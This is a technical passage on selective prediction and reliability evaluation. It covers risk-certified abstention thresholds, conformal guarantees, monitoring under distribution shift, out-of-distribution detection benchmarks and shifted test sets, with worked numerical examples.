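Costs can also be hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It may be easier to set a limit on the error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that a known cost, a target risk and a target coverage all lead to the same form of rule, which accepts inputs whose true probability of error is below a cutoff and, if necessary, chooses at random among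 those exactly at the cutoff.

The cutoffs differ because Chow's rule applies to each answer separately, while a target risk applies to the average over all accepted answers. If the target for B is 5%, the operator can accept all 800 answers that are 98% likely to be correct and about 65, chosen at random, of those that are 58% likely to be correct. Each of those 65 has a 42% chance of being wrong, but the average risk is still 5%. An operator who finds such answers unacceptable also needs a limit on the risk of individual answers.

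Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that with perfectly calibrated probabilities, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. Calibration is rarely perfect, so the operator needs labelled data to measure the error rate at a given threshold.

### Finding a threshold with held-out data

The procedure uses a calibration set, which here means labelled examples that the developer has not used to train or tune the model.

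1. Fix the model, the prompt, the confidence score and the rule for marking answers right or wrong.
2. Run the model on the calibration set and rank its answers by confidence. Choose a list of K candidate thresholds without looking at which answers are right.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true selective risk, corrected for having tried K thresholds.
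5. Choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound is at or below the target. If none qualifies, the data can't support that target.
6. Apply the chosen threshold to fresh labelled data and report the selective risk and coverage.

Without the bound in step 4, the operator could easily choose a threshold that met the target on the calibration data only by chance. Suppose the target is a 2% error rate and a threshold accepts 500 calibration answers, of which 10, or exactly 2%, are wrong. If the true error rate were 2.5%, a sample of 500 would still contain 10 or fewer errors about 29% of the time.

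The usual bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, *b*, which solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. With δ = 0.05, *b* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. For 10 errors in 500 accepted answers, this one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3.4%. To certify an error rate of at most 2% with the same confidence and number of answers, the model could make at most four errors.

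*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies this procedure to language models. It also gives a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the same 500 answers, this bound is 7.5%, so the exact bound is worth the extra computation when errors are rare.

When the model makes no errors on the n accepted answers, the bound b satisfies (1 − b)^n = δ. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence therefore requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, or at least 299 accepted answers. If the model makes one error, it requires at least 473.

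| Target risk | Error-free answers needed, one threshold | Error-free answers needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 2% | 149 | 297 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

These numbers count only accepted answers. At 20% coverage, the operator has to label about 1,500 examples to get 299 accepted ones.

The last column includes the correction for testing several thresholds. Each bound has a chance δ of being too low, so the chance that at least one of K bounds is too low can reach K times δ. Computing each bound with δ/K keeps that chance to at most δ. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 10 errors in 500 rises from 3.4% to about 4.5%. Dong and Shinnou's theorem includes this correction, but their printed algorithm omits it and tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, so the algorithm as printed does not provide the stated guarantee.

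Alternatively, the operator can choose a threshold using one labelled set and compute a single bound using another, with no correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes both options for a system that checks mathematical answers by translating them into a formal language. Its guarantee covers the whole fixed system, including answer generation, translation and proof search, so changing any of these steps, for example by using a new model version, requires recalibration.

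### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), finds the threshold by binary search. It starts near the middle of the ranked calibration set and computes the exact bound there. If the bound is below the target, SGR moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one. The search takes about log₂ *m* steps for *m* examples, or 13 for 5,000, and SGR divides δ by the number of steps. It returns the last threshold and its bound, which the operator should compare with the target.

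The guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a poor score lowers coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the maximum softmax probability with δ = 0.001. They calibrated on half of each labelled set and tested on the other half.

| Data and network | Target risk | Test risk | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |
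| ImageNet, ResNet-50, right class among top five | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

Test risk stayed below the target in every run the paper reports, but the reported bounds are lower than the paper's own formula gives. In the first row of results, SGR accepted 78.22% of about 5,000 calibration images and misclassified 0.79% of those, or about 31 of 3,911. With δ = 0.001 and 13 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, while the paper reports 0.99%. The experiments therefore show that the thresholds worked on one set of test images, but they don't establish with 99.9% confidence that the error rate was below 1%.

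Another weakness of the proof is that it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, although the search uses the errors at one threshold to decide which to try next. A safer correction covers every threshold the search could have reached. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) does this by dividing δ by the size of the calibration set. With 5,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.001, this moderately increases the number of error-free answers needed to certify an error rate of at most 1%, from 943 to 1,535.

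### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but its standard form returns a set of possible answers, such as "poodle or terrier", that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. The method gives every calibration example a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output. For a 90% guarantee with 999 examples, it takes the 900th smallest score as a cutoff. The set for a new input then includes every label whose score is at or below that cutoff. The guarantee holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one would not change their joint distribution.

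A 90% guarantee for the sets doesn't keep the error rate below 10% for a system that answers only when the set contains one label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right label, 400 sets have only one label, and the 100 sets that miss the right label are all among those 400. The system's selective risk is then 25%.

Conformal abstention methods apply the same ideas to single answers. Some limit the probability that the model both answers and is wrong, which is the generalized risk from the previous section. If a model answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 4% of all questions, its generalized risk is 4%, but one in five accepted answers is wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among accepted answers is more useful, because users can see whether the model answered. Generalized risk may still be the right measure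 for a service whose goal is to limit its total number of errors.

| Method | Quantity it limits | Type of guarantee | Usual assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound, as above | Error rate among accepted answers | Holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets | Independent examples from the same distribution |
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the right answer | On average over calibration sets and new inputs | Exchangeable examples |
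| Conformal risk control for abstention | Chance of answering and being wrong | On average over calibration sets and new inputs | Exchangeable examples |

An average guarantee is weaker for an operator who will calibrate only once. If half of all calibration sets led to a risk of 3% and half to 7%, an average target of 5% would hold, but the operator would have a 50% chance of getting a threshold with 7% risk. A held-out bound limits the chance of getting a threshold with risk above 5% to δ. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides this stronger guarantee for a general class of risks and tests it for selective classification on 100 random splits of ImageNet data, with a target of 15% and δ = 0.1. With that δ, up to about one calibration set in ten may give a threshold that misses the target.

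Conformal methods can also control the error rate among accepted answers on average, but the proof is harder because this rate can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a running total in which each accepted error adds 1 − α and each accepted right answer subtracts α, the target error rate. At α = 5%, 19 right answers offset one error. An earlier method picks the loosest threshold with an acceptable total. The paper constructs an example in which that method exceeds its target even though all the data come from one distribution.

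The correction starts from a threshold that has a safety margin on separate data, then loosens it to accept only a limited number of additional answers. The margin matters most at low coverage. If the number of wrong accepted answers exceeds what the target allows by 1% of all inputs, and the model answers 20% of inputs, the error rate among accepted answers exceeds its target by 0.01/0.20, or five percentage points.

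### How much coverage a target leaves

Even with a perfect confidence score, a model that is wrong on a share μ of inputs must abstain on some of them to bring its selective risk down to a target α below μ. If it abstains only on errors, it has to abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of inputs, so its coverage is at most its accuracy divided by 1 − α. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that translate questions into database queries, cites a result by Kotte that makes this a limit for any method that assumes nothing about the data distribution.

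In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) applied SGR to a hard scientific task, identifying molecules from mass spectra. Their model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. It ranked the correct molecule first for 13.1% of test spectra and in the top 20 for 47.6%. The researchers set δ = 0.001, calibrated on half of the test set and evaluated on the other half.

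With a target risk of 50% for the top-20 list, SGR kept up to 87% of the spectra, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 95%. For the single best candidate, the maximum coverage at the same target is 26%, and SGR could certify only a small subset. The measured risk was below the target at every tested point. The test set has 17,556 spectra but only 2,998 molecules, so errors on spectra of the same molecule may occur together. The binomial bound assumes errors are independent, so it may be too optimistic about new molecules. The candidate lists also always include the right molecule, which a real database may not contain.

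*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that a Qwen model was wrong on 43.9% of English questions. Answering only the 20% of questions where it was most confident reduced the error rate to 9.8%. A confidence score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one could have reached the same error rate at 62% coverage, so the confidence score caused more of the lost coverage than the model's accuracy did. These are observed error rates without a confidence bound, so a hospital with a firm 10% limit would probably have to accept fewer than 20% of the answers.

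### When the deployment data differ

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. In the medical study, the same model had an error rate of 35.4% on Arabic questions at 20% coverage, more than three times the English figure. The two sets contain different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap, but certifying a threshold on one set would give little assurance about the error rate on the other.

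A change in the mix of inputs can break a guarantee even if the model treats each kind of input as before. Suppose an assistant accepts 80% of supported requests, answers 2% of those incorrectly, and wrongly accepts 30% of unsupported requests. Its selective risk, the error rate among accepted requests, is 4.4% if 6.25% of requests are unsupported and 15.6% if 30% are.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured this effect on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. When 30% of requests were unsupported, the old threshold gave a precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) of only 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration examples to match the new mix, which was known exactly, restored precision to 93.5%, with coverage of 45.5%. Using an estimated mix gave higher coverage but lower precision.

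For covariate shift, the corresponding weight for an input *x* is P_new(*x*)/P_cal(*x*), which is how much more common the input has become since calibration. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that a finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights also requires controlling the estimation errors. Weights can't help with kinds of input that the calibration set doesn't contain.

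Reweighting fails completely when the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, for example when a company changes its refund policy. Only new labels can reveal this change. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating on new labels after a 5% shift of this kind restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated system abstained on everything.

An operator can look for such changes by regularly labelling a random sample of accepted answers. Checking an ordinary 95% bound every day would eventually produce a false alarm, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the operator checks. Their test, as described in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), computes a lower bound on the average risk since deployment and an upper bound on the original risk. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds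 the upper bound, sometimes by an agreed tolerance.

This average reacts slowly. If the error rate jumps from 2% to 10% after 1,000 labelled answers, the average after another 200 is only about 3.3%. Small shifts are even harder to detect. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring caught a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. According to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), such tests control false alarms but can't guarantee safety under future shifts without further assumptions about those shifts. Users have already received wrong answers by the time an alarm sounds, so an operator who expects changes should set a stricter threshold from the start.

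## Detecting inputs from unknown classes

A threshold that controls errors on familiar inputs does little to prevent errors on new kinds of input. When a dog-breed classifier is given a picture of a coyote, the only useful output is a warning that the input is unfamiliar. Open-set recognition tests whether the model's scores can provide that warning.

### The test protocol

1. Choose the known classes and train or fine-tune the model on these classes alone.
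2. Build a test set from new images of the known classes and images of classes that are not on the list. Mark each image as known or unknown.
3. Compute one score per image, higher when the image seems less familiar.
4. Measure how well the score separates the two groups.

The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that an unknown image scores higher than a known one. The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@95. It is the share of known images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the unknown ones.

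Papers use FPR@95 for two different quantities. Suppose a detector gives only three scores:

| Score | Known images | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 650 | 50 |
| Medium | 300 | 100 |
| High | 50 | 850 |

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark of detection methods, counts unknown images as the positive cases. Catching 95% of them requires flagging every image with a medium or high score, including 350 known images, so FPR@95 is 35%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts 95% of the known images and reports the share of unknown images that get through, so FPR@95 is 15%. AUROC is 0.925 under both conventions.

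Some detectors have settings to tune, and tuning them on the test images inflates the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore use separate unknown classes for training, tuning and testing. In the first version of their benchmark, the unknown classes for training and testing overlapped, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

Results also depend on how much the unknown images differ from the training images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's objects and animals, the house numbers in the SVHN dataset are far unknowns, while CIFAR-100's similar photographs of 100 other classes are near unknowns. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide unknowns by meaning in this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its unknown test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore refers to the test sets that were harder for detectors in 2023, and a new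 kind of detector may do worse on different images.

### Scores based on class probabilities

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability:

U(*x*) = 1 − max_k p(*y* = k | *x*).

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's maximum softmax probability to detect inputs from unknown classes. They had observed that correctly classified images tend to get higher maximum probabilities than misclassified or unknown ones. The method needs no extra training and no examples of unknown classes.

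The overall level of the logits may help detect inputs from unknown classes, but the softmax function discards it. Logits of 9, 6 and 5 give a maximum probability of 0.94, and so do logits of 3, 0 and −1, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A detector that uses the largest logit can treat the second input as less familiar, because its largest logit is 3 rather than 9.

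Early improvements on the baseline proved smaller than they first appeared. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which widens the gap in softmax scores between known and unknown images. The paper reported that ODIN cut the share of unknown images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, with 95% of known images accepted. Zhang and colleagues later excluded two of the paper's test sets from their own benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images made detection trivial. On the benchmark's near unknowns, ODIN did worse than the baseline for both CIFAR-10 (AUROC 82.9% against 88.0%) and ImageNet (74.8% against 76.0%).

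### Mahalanobis distance

Another family of detectors uses the model's features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class. Each class has its own mean μ_k, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. For an input with features *z*, the distance to class *k* is

MD_k(*z*) = (*z* − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_k),

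and the detector's score is the smallest distance over all classes. The factor Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much each feature normally varies, so a difference of 2 counts for more in a feature that is usually stable.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance:

RMD_k(*z*) = MD_k(*z*) − MD_0(*z*).

MD_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class. The score is again the smallest value over the classes.

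An example with two features shows why this helps. The first separates dogs from wolves, with a mean of −3 for dogs and 3 for wolves. The second, brightness, has a mean of 0 for both. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the dataset has equal numbers of dogs and wolves, the first feature has a variance of 10 over the whole dataset, while brightness still has a variance of 1.

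| Image | Features | MD | MD_0 | Relative MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bright dog | (−3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| Coyote in normal light | (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The plain distance ranks the dog as less familiar than the coyote because of the dog's brightness. Brightness adds 16 to both of the dog's distances, so the relative distance cancels it and ranks the coyote as less familiar.

Real networks have hundreds of features, and many small irrelevant differences can add up to more than the useful ones. When Ren and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images, the unknown images were farther away than known ones in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions, both were about equally far away. Subtracting MD_0 removed most of the contribution from those remaining directions and raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

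Because of this correction, the relative score can miss an unknown input that differs only in features the known classes share. In the example, a house number with features (−3, 10) has a plain distance of 100 but a relative distance of −0.9, the same as the dog's.

Whether the correction is worthwhile also depends on fine-tuning, as these AUROCs from Ren and colleagues show:

| Test | Model | Plain | Relative | Maximum softmax |
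|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, not fine-tuned | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CLINC requests | BERT, not fine-tuned | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| CLINC requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Genomic sequences | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't separate the classes, so the relative score has little left to correct. The exception was genomics, where the plain score got worse late in training even as the classifier became more accurate.

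*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the length of the feature vector varies strongly, which conflicts with the Mahalanobis score's assumption that features follow Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved detection across 44 image models, and the normalized score also beat other recent detectors. An evaluator who uses Mahalanobis scores should therefore include the normalized version.

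### What the Plex study found

Tran and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability for fine-tuned vision models. They also tested detection without fine-tuning, which they call zero-shot, although fitting the Gaussians still requires labelled images of the known classes. The last column uses relative Mahalanobis distance on a large Plex model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while the other columns use models pretrained on JFT.

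| Known vs unknown | Unmodified, large | Plex, small | Plex, large | Plex, large, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN (far) | 0.932 | 0.882 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.986 | 0.957 | 0.988 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.929 | 0.864 | 0.954 | 0.915 |
| ImageNet vs Places365 (near) | 0.828 | 0.773 | 0.831 | – |

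Model size affected detection more than Plex's other changes did. In distinguishing ImageNet images from those in Places365, a dataset of scenes, the large Plex had an AUROC 0.058 higher than the small Plex, but only 0.003 higher than the large unmodified model.

Fine-tuning the same ImageNet-21K model raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.919 to 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In the second comparison, the share of pairs of known-class and unknown-class inputs that the detector put in the wrong order fell from about 8% to 2%. Tran and colleagues describe the zero-shot results as close to the fine-tuned ones, which is fair for the first comparison but less so for the second.

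The relative score beat the plain one in nearly every zero-shot test. For the large ImageNet-21K model, the only exception was a far test, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the plain score reached 0.956 and the relative score 0.932. This fits the weakness in the house-number example, though a single case can't confirm the explanation.

For text, the team built NaLUE, a collection of requests to digital assistants covering about 260 intents. A model maps a request such as ordering dinner through Uber Eats to three labels: food delivery, Uber and order. Far unknowns are requests for services outside every known area. To create near unknowns, the team held out 20% of the intents in each area, so an unknown request may share its first two labels with known ones. With average conditional entropy as the score, Plex had an AUROC of 0.997 on far requests and 0.890 on near ones. An assistant that flags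 almost every request from an unrelated field can therefore still miss unsupported requests that resemble supported ones.

### OpenOOD and newer models

Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods under one protocol. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, measured by AUROC:

| Detector | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
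| Largest logit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| ReAct (limits large activations) | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH (prunes activations) | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ASH with AugMix training | 82.2% | 96.1% |

Changing the detector alone raised AUROC by up to 10.5 points on far unknowns but only 2.2 on near ones. AugMix, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, added another 4 points on near unknowns. No detector performed best in every test. ASH, the best in this comparison, scored 75.3% on near unknowns for CIFAR-10, below the softmax baseline's 88.0%. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work well with another dataset or network.

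Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-spectrum test, which adds blurred, redrawn and newly collected images of the known classes to the known group. AUROC on near unknowns fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax baseline. Many detectors reacted to changes in style as well as to new classes.

Large pretrained models improved on some of these results. DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, beat a supervised classifier of the same size in every detection test after the researchers trained a final layer for it. CLIP, a vision-language model, can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. Used this way, it did much better than the supervised classifier on far unknowns but had mixed results on near unknowns. Most detectors in 2023 did not work with CLIP in this mode, so the comparison probably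 understates what vision-language models can do.

For models such as CLIP, an "unknown" class may only be one that is missing from the current list of class names. A user can add coyotes to the list by typing the word, and the pretraining data may already include thousands of coyote images. The test then measures whether CLIP can detect that an image belongs to no class on the list. This is useful, but it doesn't show how the model handles something absent from its pretraining data.

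More recent results show that scaling up models has not solved the problem of detecting near unknowns. Li and colleagues tested models up to a giant version of DINOv2, pretrained on internet-scale data. Larger models generally did better, but on ImageNet-OOD, a set of near unknowns, their features improved only slowly, and even the best detectors still had substantial error.

### When unknown inputs are rare

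AUROC doesn't depend on how common unknown inputs are, but the share of flagged inputs that are actually unknown does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, and a detector flags 90% of the unknown inputs and 10% of the known ones. It flags 90 unknown inputs and 990 known ones, so only about 8% of the flagged inputs are unknown.

| | Unknown | Known | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
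| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |

If a detector flags 90% of inputs from unknown classes and 10% of inputs from known classes, and 100 of 10,000 inputs come from unknown classes, it raises 1,080 alarms, of which only 90 (8.3%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, 90% of its alarms would be correct. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.965, which most papers would present as a strong result.

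If the operator raises the threshold until half of the alarms are correct, the detector catches only about 49% of the unknown inputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed unknown input causes. AUROC alone does not show this tradeoff.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the share of correct alarms over all detection rates, does reflect the mix of known and unknown inputs. On the near NaLUE requests, Plex had an AUROC of 0.890 but an AUPRC of only 0.543. The best method also depended on the measure, with Monte Carlo dropout having the highest AUROC (0.917) and BatchEnsemble the highest AUPRC (0.627). Since AUPRC changes with the share of unknown inputs, an evaluator should compute it for the share expected in use, or report the number of false alarms per day at a few detection rates.

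### Whether a more accurate classifier is enough

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's ability to detect unknown classes is highly correlated with its accuracy on known ones. The correlation held across network designs and training methods. By improving that accuracy, they got a simple detection score, the largest logit, to match the best published results on several benchmarks. A classifier that has learned precise features of every dog breed is plausibly less likely to mistake a coyote for one of them.

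The Plex results support this view, since larger and more accurate models detected unknown classes better. But Zhang and colleagues found that two transformer networks had no clear advantage over ResNet-50 in detection, even though they were more accurate on ImageNet (81.1% and 81.6%, compared with 76.2%). They suspect that most detectors suit older designs like ResNet. ReAct and ASH did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did better.

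Detection can also improve without any gain in accuracy. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on extra images from other classes, teaching it to spread its probabilities evenly across the known classes when it sees such images. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC on near unknowns from 88.0% to 94.8%, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6%. Improving the classifier is a sensible first step, but measuring its accuracy can't replace testing detection.

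### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither the softmax score nor a feature distance directly measures whether an input comes from a new class. The softmax score measures whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and a feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual for that model.

Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. When Li and colleagues used the probability-based scores to separate only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

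An image from an unknown class can also have nearly the same features as images from a known class. The researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. It was 95% accurate on the known classes, but dogs had almost the same features as cats because the training task didn't require the network to distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

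To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, information a real detector wouldn't have. Even with the giant DINOv2, this classifier had an error (1 − AUROC) of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They overstate this result by calling the error irreducible, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Actual detectors did worse, partly because they had no way to select the right features. Selecting the best features for each unknown dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best selection for one dataset hurt detection on others.

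The language experiment is less convincing. A model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its pairs may have been correct.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** improved detection on most of their tests with new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes.
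- **An extra "unknown" class** worked only when the training examples resembled the later unknowns. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an unknown class made of cups and skyscrapers could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Uncertainty about the model's parameters**, which ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate, shrinks as the training set grows. In one experiment, detection got worse with more data from the known classes.

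Modelling the inputs directly doesn't guarantee good detection either. In an example from Li and colleagues, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be unknown. Its AUROC is 0.855, while a badly wrong model that scores larger numbers as more unusual reaches 0.921. Which model is the better detector depends on where the unknown inputs are, which can't be learned from the known data.

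This argument shows that no detector built only from known classes can be reliable against every unknown. Detectors can still be useful, because AUROCs well above 0.5 on many datasets show that uncertainty and novelty often occur together. Evaluators should include unknown inputs that share features with a known class, since a detector may correctly reject textures and house numbers but still accept every dog as a cat.

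### Known objects in "unknown" test sets

A test set of unknown classes may contain objects from the known ones. A photograph filed under "bedroom", for example, can have a cat on the bed. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their CIFAR test sets and 1,305 from another because of such overlaps. For ImageNet, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein hand-curated a replacement set, NINCO, in *In or Out?* (2023). It has 5,879 images and is now one of OpenOOD's two sets of near unknowns for ImageNet.

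Even a few mislabelled images can distort the results. Suppose 10% of the "unknown" images actually show known objects, and a perfect detector scores these like other known images. Its AUROC is 0.95 instead of 1, because by the test's labels it ranks a mislabelled image correctly against a known one only half the time. Its FPR@95 is 50% instead of 0, because flagging 95% of the "unknown" images requires flagging half of the mislabelled ones, and the same threshold flags half of all known images. If the evaluator instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of known images, the detector accepts only 9.5% of the "unknown" images.

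If a test image labelled "unknown" actually shows a known class, such as a cat, the model that recognizes the cat most confidently gets the worst score for that image. These errors therefore penalize good classifiers in particular. Before comparing detectors, an evaluator should check the "unknown" images that were scored as most familiar, since they are the most likely to be mislabelled.

### Judging unknown inputs and ordinary errors together

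*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that, for most applications, it is unrealistic to assume that failures come only from new classes and never from changes to the input that leave its label the same. A wrong answer harms the user whether the input belongs to an unknown class or a known one. Open-set tests don't account for errors on known classes, because they count every input from those classes as one to accept, even if the model's answer is wrong.

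Suppose a classifier receives 900 inputs from known classes and 100 from unknown classes, and it classifies 810 of the known inputs correctly. Detector G flags exactly the 100 unknown inputs. Detector H flags 80 of the unknown inputs and 70 of the 90 misclassified known inputs.

| Detector | Unknown inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 100% | 0% | 90 of 900 (10.0%) |
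| H | 80% | 7.8% | 40 of 850 (4.7%) |

G is perfect by any open-set measure, but H more than halves the error rate for the user. The same distinction applies to Li and colleagues' criticism that softmax scores flag ambiguous known images. Such a score is a poor detector of new classes, but it may be a good detector of errors.

The full-spectrum test in OpenOOD has the same limitation. It counts a flag on any image from a known class as a false alarm, even though ResNet-50 classified only 54.4% of those images correctly. Part of the large fall in AUROC may therefore come from detectors correctly flagging images that the classifier got wrong.

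Detection of new classes is still worth measuring separately. An assistant can ask a customer to clarify an ambiguous request, but it has to decline a request for a service that doesn't exist. A developer may fix ordinary errors with more training data, but may need to add a new label for an unknown class that appears often. An evaluator can draw a risk-coverage curve using a realistic share of unknown inputs and count every accepted unknown input as an error. Reporting the open-set AUROC for near and far unknowns next to the curve then measures detection separately.

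## Testing performance when the data change

A model can recognize every unknown class and still fail on known classes that look different from its training data. Measuring such failures requires a test set that differs from the training data in a known way.

### Building a shifted test set

The most informative test sets change one thing and keep the rest fixed, so that a drop in accuracy suggests that change is the cause. Camelyon17 and iWildCam, in the table below, belong to WILDS, a benchmark of data shifts from real applications.

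| Test set | What changes | What stays fixed | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, simulated weather or compression | The photographs and their labels | Reliance on fine detail in the pixels |
| ImageNetV2 | The photographs | The classes and the collection procedure | Reliance on quirks of the original collection |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions replace photographs | The classes | Reliance on photographic texture |
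| RETINA, country shift | The patients and the equipment | The diagnosis and the grading scale | Reliance on features of one population or device |
| Camelyon17 | The hospital that supplied the tissue slides | The question (does this patch contain a tumour?) | Reliance on one laboratory's staining |
| iWildCam | The locations of the wildlife cameras | The task of naming the species | Reliance on familiar backgrounds and angles |
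| HANS | Shared words no longer signal that one sentence follows from another | The task and its labels | A word-matching shortcut |
| CivilComments, identity groups | Every comment mentions a gender, religion or other identity | The question (is this comment toxic?) | Treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity |

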